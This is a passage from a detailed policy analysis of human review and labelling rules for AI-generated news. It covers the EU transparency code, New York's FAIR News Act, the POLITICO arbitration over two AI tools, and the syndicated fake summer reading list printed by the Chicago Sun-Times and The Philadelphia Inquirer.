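Suppose a news agency labels an unreviewed, AI-written storm warning and sends it to 40 newspapers, one of which removes the label. That newspaper did not use the AI system, so it probably hasn't broken Article 50(4). The Commission advises deployers to take proportionate steps to keep labels visible, for example through contracts with distributors, and Stephenson Harwood recommends reviewing those contracts. A contract would give the agency grounds to complain, but the newspaper's readers would already have seen the warning without a label. If the newspaper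 used its own AI tool to rewrite the warning, it would become a deployer and have to label or review the text itself.

Hidden marks are a limited backup, especially for text. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the Code relies on a watermark, an imperceptible pattern in the wording that software can detect. According to the Code, watermarks may be less reliable in shorter texts than in very long ones. Very short texts are exempt, so a three-sentence summary would probably not need a watermark.

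In *Transparency as Architecture*, Schmitt, Sahitaj and colleagues (2026) examined fact-checking systems and concluded that tracking where content came from was not feasible when editors revised it repeatedly and the model's output varied.

### Doubts about the exemption and the case for it

Veronika Macurova Krizova, an intellectual property lawyer responsible for AI policy at Czech Television, took part in the working groups that helped develop the Code, but she is sceptical about how the exemption will work. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," she told the Reuters Institute, referring to the extracts that AI tools provide as evidence for their answers. She warned that a journalist can easily go one step further and end up with an almost finished article.

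This is a prediction, and she gave no figures, but the weakness is real. An editor could skip the sources, perhaps out of fatigue, and still sincerely believe that she had reviewed the text. The Code's records would not show that she had skipped them.

There is still a good case for the exemption. The Code describes the label as information about a text's origin, not its trustworthiness. The origin matters less to readers if an editor has checked the facts and the publisher is legally responsible for them. Without the exemption, a newspaper would have to put the same label on a carefully checked translation as on an article that nobody had read, and would have less reason to pay for checking. Readers might also stop noticing a label that appeared on almost everything.

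The European Media Freedom Act also encourages human review. Under the Act, news organisations can get extra protection when a very large platform wants to suspend or restrict their content. Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* explains that, to qualify, they must declare, among other things, that they don't provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. A publisher that made this declaration but only pretended to review its AI text would be making a false statement as well as leaving off a label. A platform would probably find the pretence as hard to prove as a regulator would.

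## New York's bill on human review of AI-written news

EU law lets a publisher choose between reviewing an AI-written text and labelling it. In New York, two Democratic state legislators, Senator Patricia Fahy and Assemblymember Nily Rozic, proposed requiring both in the NY FAIR (Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements) News Act. Legislators removed the review requirement but kept the labelling requirement before passing the bill in June 2026.

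Fahy's bill dates from July 2025 and Rozic's matching one from August, but they did not launch the proposal publicly until 2 February 2026, backed by several media unions. The Senate passed it by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto it.

### What the legislature passed

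News reports disagreed about whether the bill still required human review. Hoodline's *Albany Targets ‘Robot Reporters’* (2026) reported that a human editor would still have to review AI material before publication. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) reported that only the labelling rule remained.

The New York State Senate's original bill, the *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), had a section on human oversight. The final version, S.8451-B in the Senate and A.8962-B in the Assembly, has no such section and does not require anyone to read a text before publication.

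| Provision | As introduced in 2025 | As passed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review before publication | Required | Removed |
| Label for the audience | Required | Required |
| Telling staff how the newsroom uses AI | Required | Removed |
| Consent before training AI on a journalist's work | Required | Removed |
| Ban on replacing workers with AI | Included | Removed |
| Safeguards for journalists' sources | Included | Removed |
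| Enforcement | No provision | Court orders and fines |

Some of the confusion probably came from old publicity. TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* reported that the safeguards for sources had survived too, using almost the same words as the sponsors had in February.

The sponsors' announcement, *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR NEWS Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), also made the review duty sound stricter than it was. It promised review by a "human employee with editorial control", but the bill required only a "human worker" with authority to approve, reject or change the automated system's decisions, so a freelancer could presumably have done the job. That wording suits hiring software better than journalism, since a news summary isn't really a decision. The bill did not require the reviewer to check facts or see the source article, and it set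 no penalty for skipping the review.

The original bill would have required the regional newspaper whose AI tool wrongly reported a library closure to have someone review the summary and to label it. Under the final version, the newspaper could publish the false summary without anyone reading it first, as long as it put a label at the top.

### Who would have to label their work

The act covers "news media", which it defines as any publication or programming that provides news, weather, traffic, sports or entertainment. The definition includes websites, newsletters and podcasts and sets no minimum size, so it would apply to a one-person newsletter as well as *The New York Times*. The act also covers any news media accessible in the state, which in theory would include a London newspaper with a few readers in Brooklyn.

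It is harder to explain why a bill about news covers entertainment programming. An AI-made cartoon might need a label even if nobody could mistake it for reporting.

The act is unclear about who must add the label. Its main sentence requires the content itself to "conspicuously imprint" the notice, and doesn't mention a publisher, broadcaster or syndicator. In its *NY Legislative Update*, the New York State Broadcasters Association warns that a local station could be liable for a national or foreign report made with AI, even if the station didn't know AI was used. The act has no exception for such cases, whereas the EU's labelling duty doesn't apply to outlets that only pass material on.

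For a written article, the label goes at the top of the page, and for audio someone has to speak it at the start.

### How much AI is "substantial"

The labelling duty applies to content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI, but the act does not define "substantially". Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, asked the Ethics and Journalism Initiative whether a newsroom could use AI to polish grammar but not to do research.

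The three verbs suggest an answer to her question. All three concern making the content, so a spelling check or a search for background documents would probably not count. The difficult case is a reporter who spends a week interviewing people and then has AI turn her notes into an article. AI wrote nearly every sentence, but she did the reporting. A court could count the words or ask where the substance came from, and the two methods would give opposite results.

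The act may not require labels in many such cases, because it exempts content that is eligible for copyright registration. Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, explains that work made wholly by AI currently gets no copyright protection because it has no human author. However, the U.S. Copyright Office holds that a larger work containing AI material can still qualify, as can a work whose author used AI as an assistive tool. The broadcasters expect the act to have little practical effect because nearly everything they broadcast is eligible.

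They may be right about a whole bulletin, but it is unclear whether a court would assess the bulletin as a whole or each item separately. The act would probably still cover fully automated items, such as match reports written from a table of scores.

The exemption depends on human authorship rather than checking. An editor who verifies every fact in an AI summary and changes nothing has probably not become its author, so New York would require a label where the EU would not. An editor who rewrites the summary in a livelier style without checking it could well avoid the label in New York but not in the EU.

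### Fines, subpoenas and injunctions

The state attorney general would enforce the act. If she suspected that a website was publishing unlabelled AI articles, she could issue subpoenas to find out how the site had made them. After giving the publisher at least five days' notice, she could ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to stop breaking the law. The court would have to find a violation but would not need proof that the missing label had harmed anyone.

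The court could also impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The act does not specify how to count offences. If 500 unlabelled articles counted as 500 offences, the total could reach $2,496,000 (one at $1,000 and 499 at $5,000). If they counted as one offence, the publisher would pay $1,000, a trivial amount for most large media companies.

An injunction is therefore the more serious threat, although it would not work as a kill switch. It would forbid further violations, but the publisher could keep using the AI tool if it added labels. A publisher that disagreed about what "substantially" means would have to print a label it considered false, withhold the article or risk punishment for disobeying a court.

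### Why the review duty disappeared

The sponsors gave no reason for dropping the human review requirement when they announced the bill's passage in Writers Guild of America East's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026). They described only the labelling rule, which they called "legally sound".

The timing and the lobbying suggest that broadcasters' objections may have led legislators to drop the human-review requirement. In *NY Legislation Impacts Station AI Use*, the New York State Broadcasters Association argued that the earlier bill violated the First Amendment's free-speech guarantee by stopping stations from broadcasting AI content that no human had reviewed. The association was meeting legislators and hoped to negotiate changes. The Senate's first amended version had already lost the requirement, but the Assembly's first amended version still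 had the oversight section, according to the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025). The Assembly printed its final version, without that section, on 29 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act*. Both chambers passed the bill a week later.

After the vote, the broadcasters noted with apparent relief that the "onerous provisions" were gone. Constitutional doubts and pressure from employers therefore both seem likely causes of the removal. It is less clear whether anyone objected strongly to human review in particular. Legislators also removed the ban on replacing workers and the requirement to bargain over AI training, which would have cost media companies far more, and they may simply have dropped the review duty along with those provisions.

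### The unions' case for a law

Many newsrooms already promise human review in their own AI policies. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild-CWA, the largest journalists' union in North America, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that newsrooms can change these policies "at will, and they're not enforceable".

Unions can get firmer promises in a contract, but contracts protect only the people they cover. In Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026), the NewsGuild of New York described the bill as a "ground floor" beneath the protections its members had negotiated. The Freelancers Union added that most freelancers have no such protection. The Communications Workers of America, the NewsGuild's parent union, cited Business Insider, which announced mass layoffs in 2025 while embracing AI and planning to publish AI-produced stories.

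These are good reasons for a legal minimum, but they support the original bill better than the final one. Schleuss argued after the vote that the act would hold newsrooms to their own guidelines, but it would do so only for labels. A newspaper that had promised to check every AI article could drop that promise without breaking the act.

The unions supported the weaker bill anyway. The NewsGuild of New York (2026) called it "an important first step" and welcomed labels backed by the threat of a fine. Labels might indirectly lead publishers that dislike announcing their use of AI to have people write more of their articles. But unlike the EU's rules, the act does not exempt a publisher from labeling an article just because a person reviewed it.

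### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The Supreme Court applied this principle to newspapers in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), striking down a Florida law that made papers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. The Court held that the Constitution protects a newspaper's editorial judgement about what to print.

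An AI label is much shorter than a candidate's reply, but the newspaper still has to publish words that the state requires. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help, goes further, arguing that singling out one technology for a label makes a newsroom take a position on a public controversy. His argument seems overstated for a fully automated weather report, where the label states a plain fact, but it is more convincing when a newsroom sincerely disputes that AI "substantially" created an article.

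New York already requires advertisers to label AI-generated performers. Rottman replies that advertising is commercial speech, which gets less constitutional protection than journalism. Calvert, writing for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, expects courts to apply strict scrutiny to the FAIR News Act. Under that test, the state would have to prove that it had a compelling reason for the law and restricted speech no more than necessary.

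The sponsors give public trust as their reason for the bill, but Calvert doubts that a label would increase it much. He cites a Pew survey in which 57% of Americans expressed low confidence that journalists act in the public's best interests. Confidence differed sharply by party, at 61% among Democrats and 25% among Republicans, including people who lean towards each party. He suspects that much of this distrust predates generative AI. The survey did not test labels, so it can't show that they would fail, but the state would need some evidence that they work.

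FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, also regards mandatory AI disclaimers as compelled speech and would rather rely on existing laws against defamation and fraud. But those laws do not cover many ordinary mistakes. The false report about the library, for example, defames nobody, and the newspaper did not intend to cheat anyone.

### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that stops someone from publishing, not a penalty imposed afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of such orders because the public never sees what they suppress. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance.

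Rottman fears that a court could use injunctions under the FAIR News Act to halt the publication of material it considers non-compliant, and that officials might use this power for political censorship. The final bill is much narrower than Minnesota's law, since a publisher can print anything with a label. But the attorney general would choose which newsrooms to investigate, including any that are investigating her. FIRE warned in June that the act could discourage critical reporting on the officials who enforce it.

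Diane Kennedy, who heads the New York News Publishers Association, objects that the attorney general could look into how journalists gather and report stories. This is probably the publishers' best practical argument, because the attorney general would likely need a newsroom's drafts and software records to tell whether an unlabeled article should have had a label. The copyright exemption doesn't remove the problem, because the attorney general might need the same records to decide whether a human was the author.

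### Would a review duty be easier to defend?

A review duty avoids the main objection to labels because it doesn't make newspapers print the state's words. It also deals more directly with false reports, which legislators gave as a reason for the act. A label appears on accurate and inaccurate AI articles alike, whereas a competent reviewer might correct the inaccurate ones. The state could compare the duty to the employment and tax laws that newspapers have to obey like any other business.

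That comparison is limited because those laws apply to businesses generally and do not tell editors how to approve an article. The original bill applied only to news media and would have barred them from publishing until someone had reviewed the text. The reviewer would have worked for the publisher and could have approved anything, so this was not government censorship in the usual sense. But the state would still have controlled part of the editorial process that *Tornillo* protects.

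The review requirement would have effectively banned some services, because nobody could review Rappler's on-demand summaries or an AI translation of a live press conference in advance. A labeling requirement would let both services continue.

Enforcement would also have been more intrusive. To prove that no one had reviewed a text, the attorney general would have needed to know who had opened it and what that person had done with it. That information might have been in messages between a reporter and an editor that also named confidential sources.

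A review requirement would probably be harder to defend in court than a label requirement, even though it could prevent more errors. A law that let publishers choose between them, as the EU's does, might have a better chance of surviving a challenge than either requirement alone. A newspaper could review the text if it objected to the state's wording, or use the label if it didn't have time for a review. The attorney general would still have to find out whether the review had happened, so the publishers' objection to investigations would remain.

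### The governor's decision

In early December, there was still no public report of a decision on the FAIR News Act. Hochul had just acted on 61 other bills, signing 40 and vetoing 21, according to Clark's *Full list* (2026).

One of the vetoes, on 20 November, was of a different AI bill. It would have required whoever owned, operated or licensed any generative AI system, such as the company behind a chatbot, to put a warning on it that its output "may be inaccurate". The veto did not affect the FAIR News Act, which is about labels on news content.

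Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the warning bill after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state legislators in 2024, including both of them. Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. Hochul objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". She worried that it would cover artistic and expressive work that nobody expects to be factual, and that it might violate federal free-speech protections.

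The governor's reasons for vetoing the warning bill give opponents of the FAIR News Act some encouragement, since the act also requires a notice and covers entertainment. But it applies to a narrower range of material, and its label would disclose how something was made without casting doubt on its accuracy. The legislature had also passed the warning bill almost unanimously, so the large majorities for the FAIR News Act don't guarantee that she will sign it.

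Hochul could also sign the act in return for changes. According to Clark, she approved at least five of the 40 bills after legislators agreed to amend them next year. A similar deal could define "substantially", exclude entertainment or protect stations that unknowingly broadcast someone else's AI material. The unions planned to write to her and step up their campaign as the deadline approached, according to NABET-CWA's *AI Legislative Victory Close for CWA Political Activists*. If she signed on the last possible day, the labelling duty would begin on 1 March 2027.

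## The POLITICO arbitration over AI tools without human oversight

While New York's legislators were removing the human review requirement from their bill, journalists at POLITICO, a news organisation that covers American politics, were enforcing a similar requirement through their union contract. An arbitrator ruled in November 2025 that the company had broken the contract by using two AI tools. In May 2026 the company agreed to stop using both.

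### What the contract required

The PEN Guild represents journalists at POLITICO and its sister publication E&E News, which covers energy and the environment. The union reached its first contract after 20 months of negotiations, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*. The agreement runs from 1 February 2024 to 31 January 2027 (Washington-Baltimore News Guild, 2024). Its article on AI begins by confirming that "POLITICO may adopt new AI technology".

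The company must give the union at least 60 calendar days' notice before using any new AI that will "materially and substantively impact" its members' duties or that may lead to layoffs among them. If the union asks, the company must bargain in good faith over the effects during that time. If the 60 days pass without an agreement, the company may go ahead with its final proposal.

The contract also regulates AI tools after they launch. When POLITICO or its employees use AI to assist in newsgathering, they must follow the company's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight". The contract lists collecting, organizing, recording and maintaining information as examples of newsgathering, but it doesn't define oversight. Oversight could mean that a person must approve each item in advance, or only that someone must watch the tool and step in if necessary.

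### Live Summaries and Report-Builder

In August 2024, POLITICO used the first tool, Live Summaries, to produce running summaries of the Democratic National Convention for its homepage. Editorial staff heard about the tool an hour before the launch, according to the journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in Techdirt's *Politico's Rushed Adoption Of Half-Cooked 'AI' Continues To Go Terribly*. One summary misspelled the name of Kamala Harris's mother, and POLITICO removed it without publishing a correction.

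The company used the tool again that October for the vice-presidential debate between JD Vance and Tim Walz, and it produced a term for migrants that POLITICO's stylebook bars. Merchant gives the term as "illegal immigrants", while NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025) gives it as "criminal migrants". Newsrooms normally let reporters quote a politician's exact words, so the fault was probably that the summary used the term as if it were POLITICO's own. The union also alleged that a summary misattributed political actions, and that POLITICO quietly removed the errors instead of following its usual correction procedure.

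The second tool, Report-Builder, launched in March 2025 for subscribers to POLITICO Pro, an expensive policy news service. POLITICO developed it with the company Capitol AI. A subscriber entered a topic and received a report of about 500 words, with a headline and citations to articles by named POLITICO journalists.

One early report referred to the "potential overturning" of *Roe v. Wade*, although the Supreme Court had overturned the abortion ruling in 2022 and POLITICO had broken the news of that decision. A staff member also asked the tool what two nonexistent groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", were lobbying Congress about. The tool described the weavers' concerns about data privacy and the plumbers' support for a tax break on tips, according to Tani's *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (2025).

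Few paying subscribers would ask about left-handed plumbers, so that test is weak evidence about ordinary use. Ariel Wittenberg, a health reporter who chairs the union, asked a more realistic question about the effect of President Biden's oil policies. She got a page-and-a-half report in which every policy was Donald Trump's. The report cited real articles by her colleagues, and she worried that readers would think the reporters had confused the two presidents.

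POLITICO told Semafor, the news site that published Tani's report, that the tool was a work in progress and that subscribers were "thrilled" with the early results. Managers compared it to a search engine for POLITICO's own reporting. The product team corrected some of the errors that staff had pointed out, including the one about *Roe*.

### The company's arguments at the hearing

The two sides presented their cases to the arbitrator on 11 July 2025, and Nieman Lab, a publication about the news business, obtained the transcript. Joe Schatz, POLITICO's deputy editor-in-chief, testified that Report-Builder was "outside the newsroom" because the product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. He argued that the newsroom's standards therefore did not apply to it, according to Roush's *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards*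 (2025). "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article," he said, as quoted in MediaPost's *AI Fail*.

Management argued that Live Summaries did not count as newsgathering either, according to TokenRing's *Landmark AI Arbitration Victory* (2025). Union members interviewed for Reiber's *AI in Court* (2025) said management had originally told the union that the summaries "were just transcripts" and did not affect reporters' jobs, because reporters don't transcribe events. If their account is accurate, management was arguing that the requirement to give notice of AI that affects members' duties did not apply.

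The comparison with a search engine is partly convincing, because Report-Builder worked from articles that journalists had already finished, and the company could say that the newsgathering was over. But unlike a search engine, which sends readers to the articles, Report-Builder wrote new sentences about them. The contract also covers AI use by "POLITICO or its employees", not just by the newsroom, so it is hard to exempt a tool on the grounds that engineers built it.

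### What the arbitrator decided

The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. Most published accounts of his decision rely on the union's announcement, *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (NewsGuild, 2025), which quotes only parts of the decision. According to the announcement, he found that POLITICO had launched both tools without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. The company had posted Live Summaries on its homepage without human editing and outside its normal content system. Report-Builder's reports had contained "glaring errors" and received no editorial review.

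The oversight duty applies only to newsgathering, so the arbitrator must have rejected the company's narrow definition of the term. Live Summaries was the easier case because it took in a live event and organised it into text, which closely matches the contract's examples. Report-Builder fits them less closely, although it did organise information that POLITICO had collected.

His findings also suggest what doesn't count as oversight. It wasn't enough for the product team to fix errors after staff complained, or for editors to be nominally in control of Live Summaries. According to MediaPost, the tool updated so quickly that the editors could barely keep up. A human on the loop needs time to read the output, and these editors apparently didn't have it.

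The ruling does not necessarily mean a person must approve every item in advance. Neither tool had effective editing, so the arbitrator may not have needed to decide how much editing would have been enough. He also limited his criticism to AI "as used in these instances", so a better tool or a more careful launch might be acceptable. He was interpreting one contract, and other arbitrators don't have to follow his ruling.

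POLITICO's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff they respected the decision. They added that the company did "not plan on being left behind", according to the full statement in Ponsford's *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (2025).

### Fourteen months from launch to shutdown

After the ruling, the two sides still had to negotiate a remedy. On 22 May 2026 the union announced that POLITICO would shut down Report-Builder and would not revive Live Summaries (NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*).

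| Stage | Time since Live Summaries launched (August 2024) | Time since Report-Builder launched (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing, July 2025 | 11 months | 4 months |
| Ruling, November 2025 | 15 months | 8 months |
| Agreement to end both tools, May 2026 | 21 months | 14 months |

The announcement gave no date for switching off Report-Builder, so subscribers may have had it for longer than 14 months. It also dated the union's first grievances over the two tools to August 2024, but Report-Builder did not exist then, so those grievances could only have been about Live Summaries.

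Much of the delay is built into the procedure. The contract allows up to 115 business days, more than five months, between the union learning of a violation and the choice of an arbitrator. It sets no deadline for the hearing or the ruling, and the company doesn't have to suspend a tool in the meantime. Apple took about six weeks to switch off its faulty news summaries, though no contract required it to.

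Arbitration is therefore a poor emergency stop, but its results can last. Apple brought its summaries back within a year, while the union says neither POLITICO tool will be available again.

### Why the union could enforce the rule

The notice requirement was the easiest part of the contract to enforce because it set a specific period of 60 days. A lack of oversight is much harder to prove, but here a senior editor testified that editorial staff did not review Report-Builder's output. If an editor had approved every report without reading it, the union would have had to show that the approvals did not amount to oversight.

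The contract also gave the union the right to file a grievance in its own name, take it to arbitration and get a "final and binding" ruling. In return, the union had promised not to strike while the contract was in force. A subscriber who relied on a false report could complain or cancel, but couldn't use the grievance procedure.

Journalists were well placed to collect the evidence because they could try Report-Builder themselves and recognise its mistakes. They printed out faulty reports and taped them to a wall in POLITICO's office. Without records like these, a summary that the company quietly deleted might have left no trace. The contract does not require POLITICO to keep a log of what its AI tools publish or who checks it.

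The final agreement probably gave the union more than the contract guaranteed. The arbitrator had no power to add to the contract, which lets POLITICO introduce AI once it has given notice and bargained. The company could perhaps have relaunched Report-Builder two months later with an editor checking each report. It has not said publicly why it gave up the tool instead, but review would have been expensive and would have made subscribers wait for answers they had been promised instantly.

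### Review rules outside a contract

Many newsrooms have written rules that are stricter than those in POLITICO's contract. In 2023 guidance, the Associated Press told its journalists to treat generative AI output as unvetted source material and check it like any other tip or document. According to Poynter's template for newsroom policies, some AI tools are built to be turned off or bypassed. Neither document gives anyone outside management a way to make a newsroom check an item or turn off a tool.

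Policies like these work better against staff than against managers, who introduced both tools at POLITICO. An editor can discipline a reporter who publishes unchecked AI text, but reporters have no such power when the company launches a tool that does the same thing.

The contract partly solved this problem by making the company's own ethical standards enforceable. But POLITICO keeps the right to change its editorial guidelines, so it could relax a standard and then comply with the weaker version. It can't, however, remove the words "human oversight" during the contract's term unless the union agrees.

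Some employers refuse to make that commitment. The *New York Times* bars its newsroom from using generative AI without human guidance and review, but its managers have resisted putting the rule in a union contract, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). The managers argue they need flexibility as the technology changes. At ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, the union held a one-day strike in April, partly over AI. Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product officer, said it was "too soon" to make promises in a multiyear contract.

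This concern is reasonable because AI models change much faster than union contracts, but it applies more to detailed technical rules than to a clause like POLITICO's, which allowed any tool after 60 days' notice and left the form of oversight open. Giving notice would have delayed Report-Builder by two months.

Other contracts are more precise about review. The technology publisher Ziff Davis agreed in 2024 that AI-generated content would have the "editorial review of human beings with editing responsibilities", according to Nieman Lab. Under that wording, Ziff Davis would struggle to argue that corrections by a product team counted as editorial review.

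At the newspaper company McClatchy, whether reporters' names appear on AI-repackaged articles can depend on whether they have a union. The company uses a tool based on Anthropic's Claude to repackage reporters' articles for different audiences. At the non-union *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania, these versions credit the reporter by name and disclose the use of AI. Reporters at the unionised *Sacramento Bee* withhold their names, so an editor or the staff as a whole gets the credit. Several McClatchy unions have filed grievances alleging that the company failed to give the advance notice their contracts require. Withholding a byline protects a reporter's reputation but does not stop the company from publishing the article.

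### Who the contract leaves out

POLITICO's contract covers editorial employees in the United States. It excludes senior managing editors and gives temporary staff only a few of its benefits. It doesn't cover the company's journalists in Europe or the freelancers who sell articles to the company. Some of these people may benefit when the union wins a case, but they can't bring one themselves.

Most American journalists have no union to represent them in a dispute over AI. About one in six belonged to one in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited by the Columbia Journalism Review. Among those who do, more are gaining contract terms that cover AI. Staff at *The Philadelphia Inquirer* approved a three-year contract with limits on AI this autumn, according to Editor & Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*.

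At POLITICO, the right to arbitration and the promise not to strike both end with the contract on 31 January 2027, unless the two sides extend or replace it.

POLITICO is testing a service that gives some energy subscribers access to its reporting inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Editor & Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. A POLITICO editor is unlikely to see the summaries these assistants write for subscribers. The company could argue that the oversight clause doesn't apply because the subscriber is the one using AI. The test will run into early 2027, so the contract may expire before an arbitrator can consider the question.

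## The 2025 summer reading list and review along a syndication chain

POLITICO both ran its AI tools and published their output, so the union knew which company to hold responsible. It is harder to tell who is responsible when a newspaper prints text from a syndicator. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* published a summer reading list in which most of the books did not exist. A freelance writer had compiled it with AI for King Features, a syndicator owned by the media company Hearst, and apparently nobody had looked up the titles.

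The list attributed 15 books to 15 real authors. Melissa Bell, chief executive of Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, said in an apology that ten of the titles and descriptions were false (quoted in Belshaw, *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*). The false titles included *Nightshade Market*, credited to Min Jin Lee, and *The Last Algorithm*, credited to Andy Weir. The first real book was the 11th entry, according to Axios' *Philadelphia Inquirer prints summer reading list full of AI-generated fake titles* (2025), so an editor who looked up the first title would have found the problem.

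The list was part of "Heat Index", a summer guide that was 56 pages long in Philadelphia and 64 in Chicago. Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, found faults in other articles in the guide. One quoted a supposed Cornell food anthropologist who does not work there and may not exist. Another quoted a real man, Mark Ellison, as a national park employee, but he told Beres and Warzel that he had never worked for the park service or communicated with the writer.

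### From the writer to the printed page

The writer, Marco Buscaglia, put the guide together in February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert* reported that he used ChatGPT and Claude. He said he normally checked AI output but had not done so this time. He was the only person in the chain who knew the list came from a chatbot, and he did not tell King.

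King should have been the next to check. Buscaglia told Beres and Warzel that he had sent in his first draft and that King had apparently distributed it without substantive changes. King has not publicly explained how it edited the guide, and Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, reported that it was unclear who at King was responsible for editing it. The company had a strict policy against using AI to create content, which covered freelancers. It also had some reason to trust Buscaglia, since his byline had appeared in a similar King insert in 2023, according to Defector, a sports and culture site.

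The Sun-Times circulation department bought the guide to save money. Bell had quickly approved the arrangement, which she later listed among five human mistakes behind the affair, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. The department did not show the guide's pages to any editor. Mariotti, a former Sun-Times columnist, quoted Bell in his newsletter as writing that the department "packaged it under a Sun-Times banner" and sent it to subscribers.

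Victor Lim, a spokesman for Chicago Public Media, said the company had never reviewed the inserts it bought from King. "We falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process," he said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*. He did not mention a contract term that obliged King to edit the guide. Chicago Public Media's own AI policy was still a draft.

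The Inquirer's editor called the use of AI in the guide a serious breach of the paper's AI policy. But the newsroom had no part in producing or editing the guide, so the people who knew the policy best never saw the pages. The paper had used King's comics, puzzles and other features for more than 40 years.

### Why nobody checked

Each organisation trusted the one before it, so the guide looked more reliable at each stage although nobody had verified anything. A freelancer's first draft became a King Features product and then a section with a newspaper's logo on the front. Defector found nothing in the section to show that King Features had produced it, so readers could not tell that the journalists whose work they trusted had neither written nor read it.

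The AI policies did not help because they were bans, and a ban works only if the writer obeys it or someone detects the breach. King and the Inquirer both prohibited AI content, but neither has described a step requiring anyone to check the guide's facts. An editor required to look up every book would have found the false titles without having to suspect AI, even if a human writer had made them up.

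Lack of money explains the missing review better than lack of time, since about three months passed between February and publication. Buscaglia, who freelanced at night after a day job, said he had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words. The Sun-Times had recently lost 20% of its editorial staff, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025), and having the remaining editors read the guide's 64 pages would have offset part of the savings that made it attractive.

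Kennedy (2025), in *That AI-generated list of fake books was published by a Hearst subsidiary*, does not really blame the newspapers' editors, because the guide came from a respected media organisation. This reasoning is fair to the editors, who never received the guide, but less convincing as a defence of the newspapers, which put their own names on its cover.

### What the newspapers could undo

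A reader discovered the problem. The times below are Chicago times, mostly from Ragan's account.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 15 May | The Inquirer publishes the guide |
| Sunday 18 May | The Sun-Times publishes it |
| Monday 19 May, early evening | A book blogger posts a photograph of the list and notes that many titles are fake |
| Tuesday 20 May, 6:04 a.m. | One of her followers posts it on the social network Bluesky, where it spreads |
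| 8:44 a.m. | An executive warns Bell, who at first takes the photograph for an AI-generated joke |
| 9:19 a.m. | The Sun-Times announces that it is looking into the matter |
| 10:46 a.m. | 404 Media publishes its first report |

The guide came out in Philadelphia three days before it appeared in Chicago. If an Inquirer reader had complained on the first day, King might have warned the Sun-Times in time, although the Sunday section may already have gone to press. A reader who noticed a problem also probably would not have known to contact King, because its name was not on the guide.

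Both newspapers removed the guide from their digital editions. The Sun-Times replaced it with a note and promised not to charge subscribers for the section, which it had sold as a premium edition, according to the statement reproduced in *Sun-Times in AI flap (Updated x2)* (Miller, 2025). It could not retrieve the printed copies, which had probably reached tens of thousands of homes, since the paper has a paid Sunday circulation of 51,000. Photographs of the printed list also spread, mostly as a warning.

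The correction also took time, with the Sun-Times's newsroom still reporting further errors in the guide nine days after its first story. Switching off the chatbot in May would have achieved nothing, because it had already generated the text in February.

### What each organisation changed

King ended its relationship with Buscaglia. King's chief executive declined to comment to Ragan, and a spokeswoman would not answer written questions about its AI policy, so it is unclear whether King now edits its inserts differently. King first said a "handful" of publications had used the guide, then told the Associated Press that only these two had.

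The Sun-Times made the most specific changes. Licensed material must now be clearly labeled with its source and must not look like the newsroom's own work. A new standards team must also review it with newsroom editors. The Inquirer said it was looking at ways to improve its vetting of supplements.

### A duty on the final publisher

The Sun-Times's new rule could become a general duty, under which whoever publishes a text must have someone review it first. That would have worked here if the reviewer had looked up even a few books. Because ten of the 15 were false, someone who picked three at random would have had only about a 2% chance of picking three real ones:

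5/15 × 4/14 × 3/13 ≈ 0.02

Spot checks are much less likely to catch errors when errors are rare. If only one book on the list had been made up, the same reviewer would have had an 80% chance of missing it.

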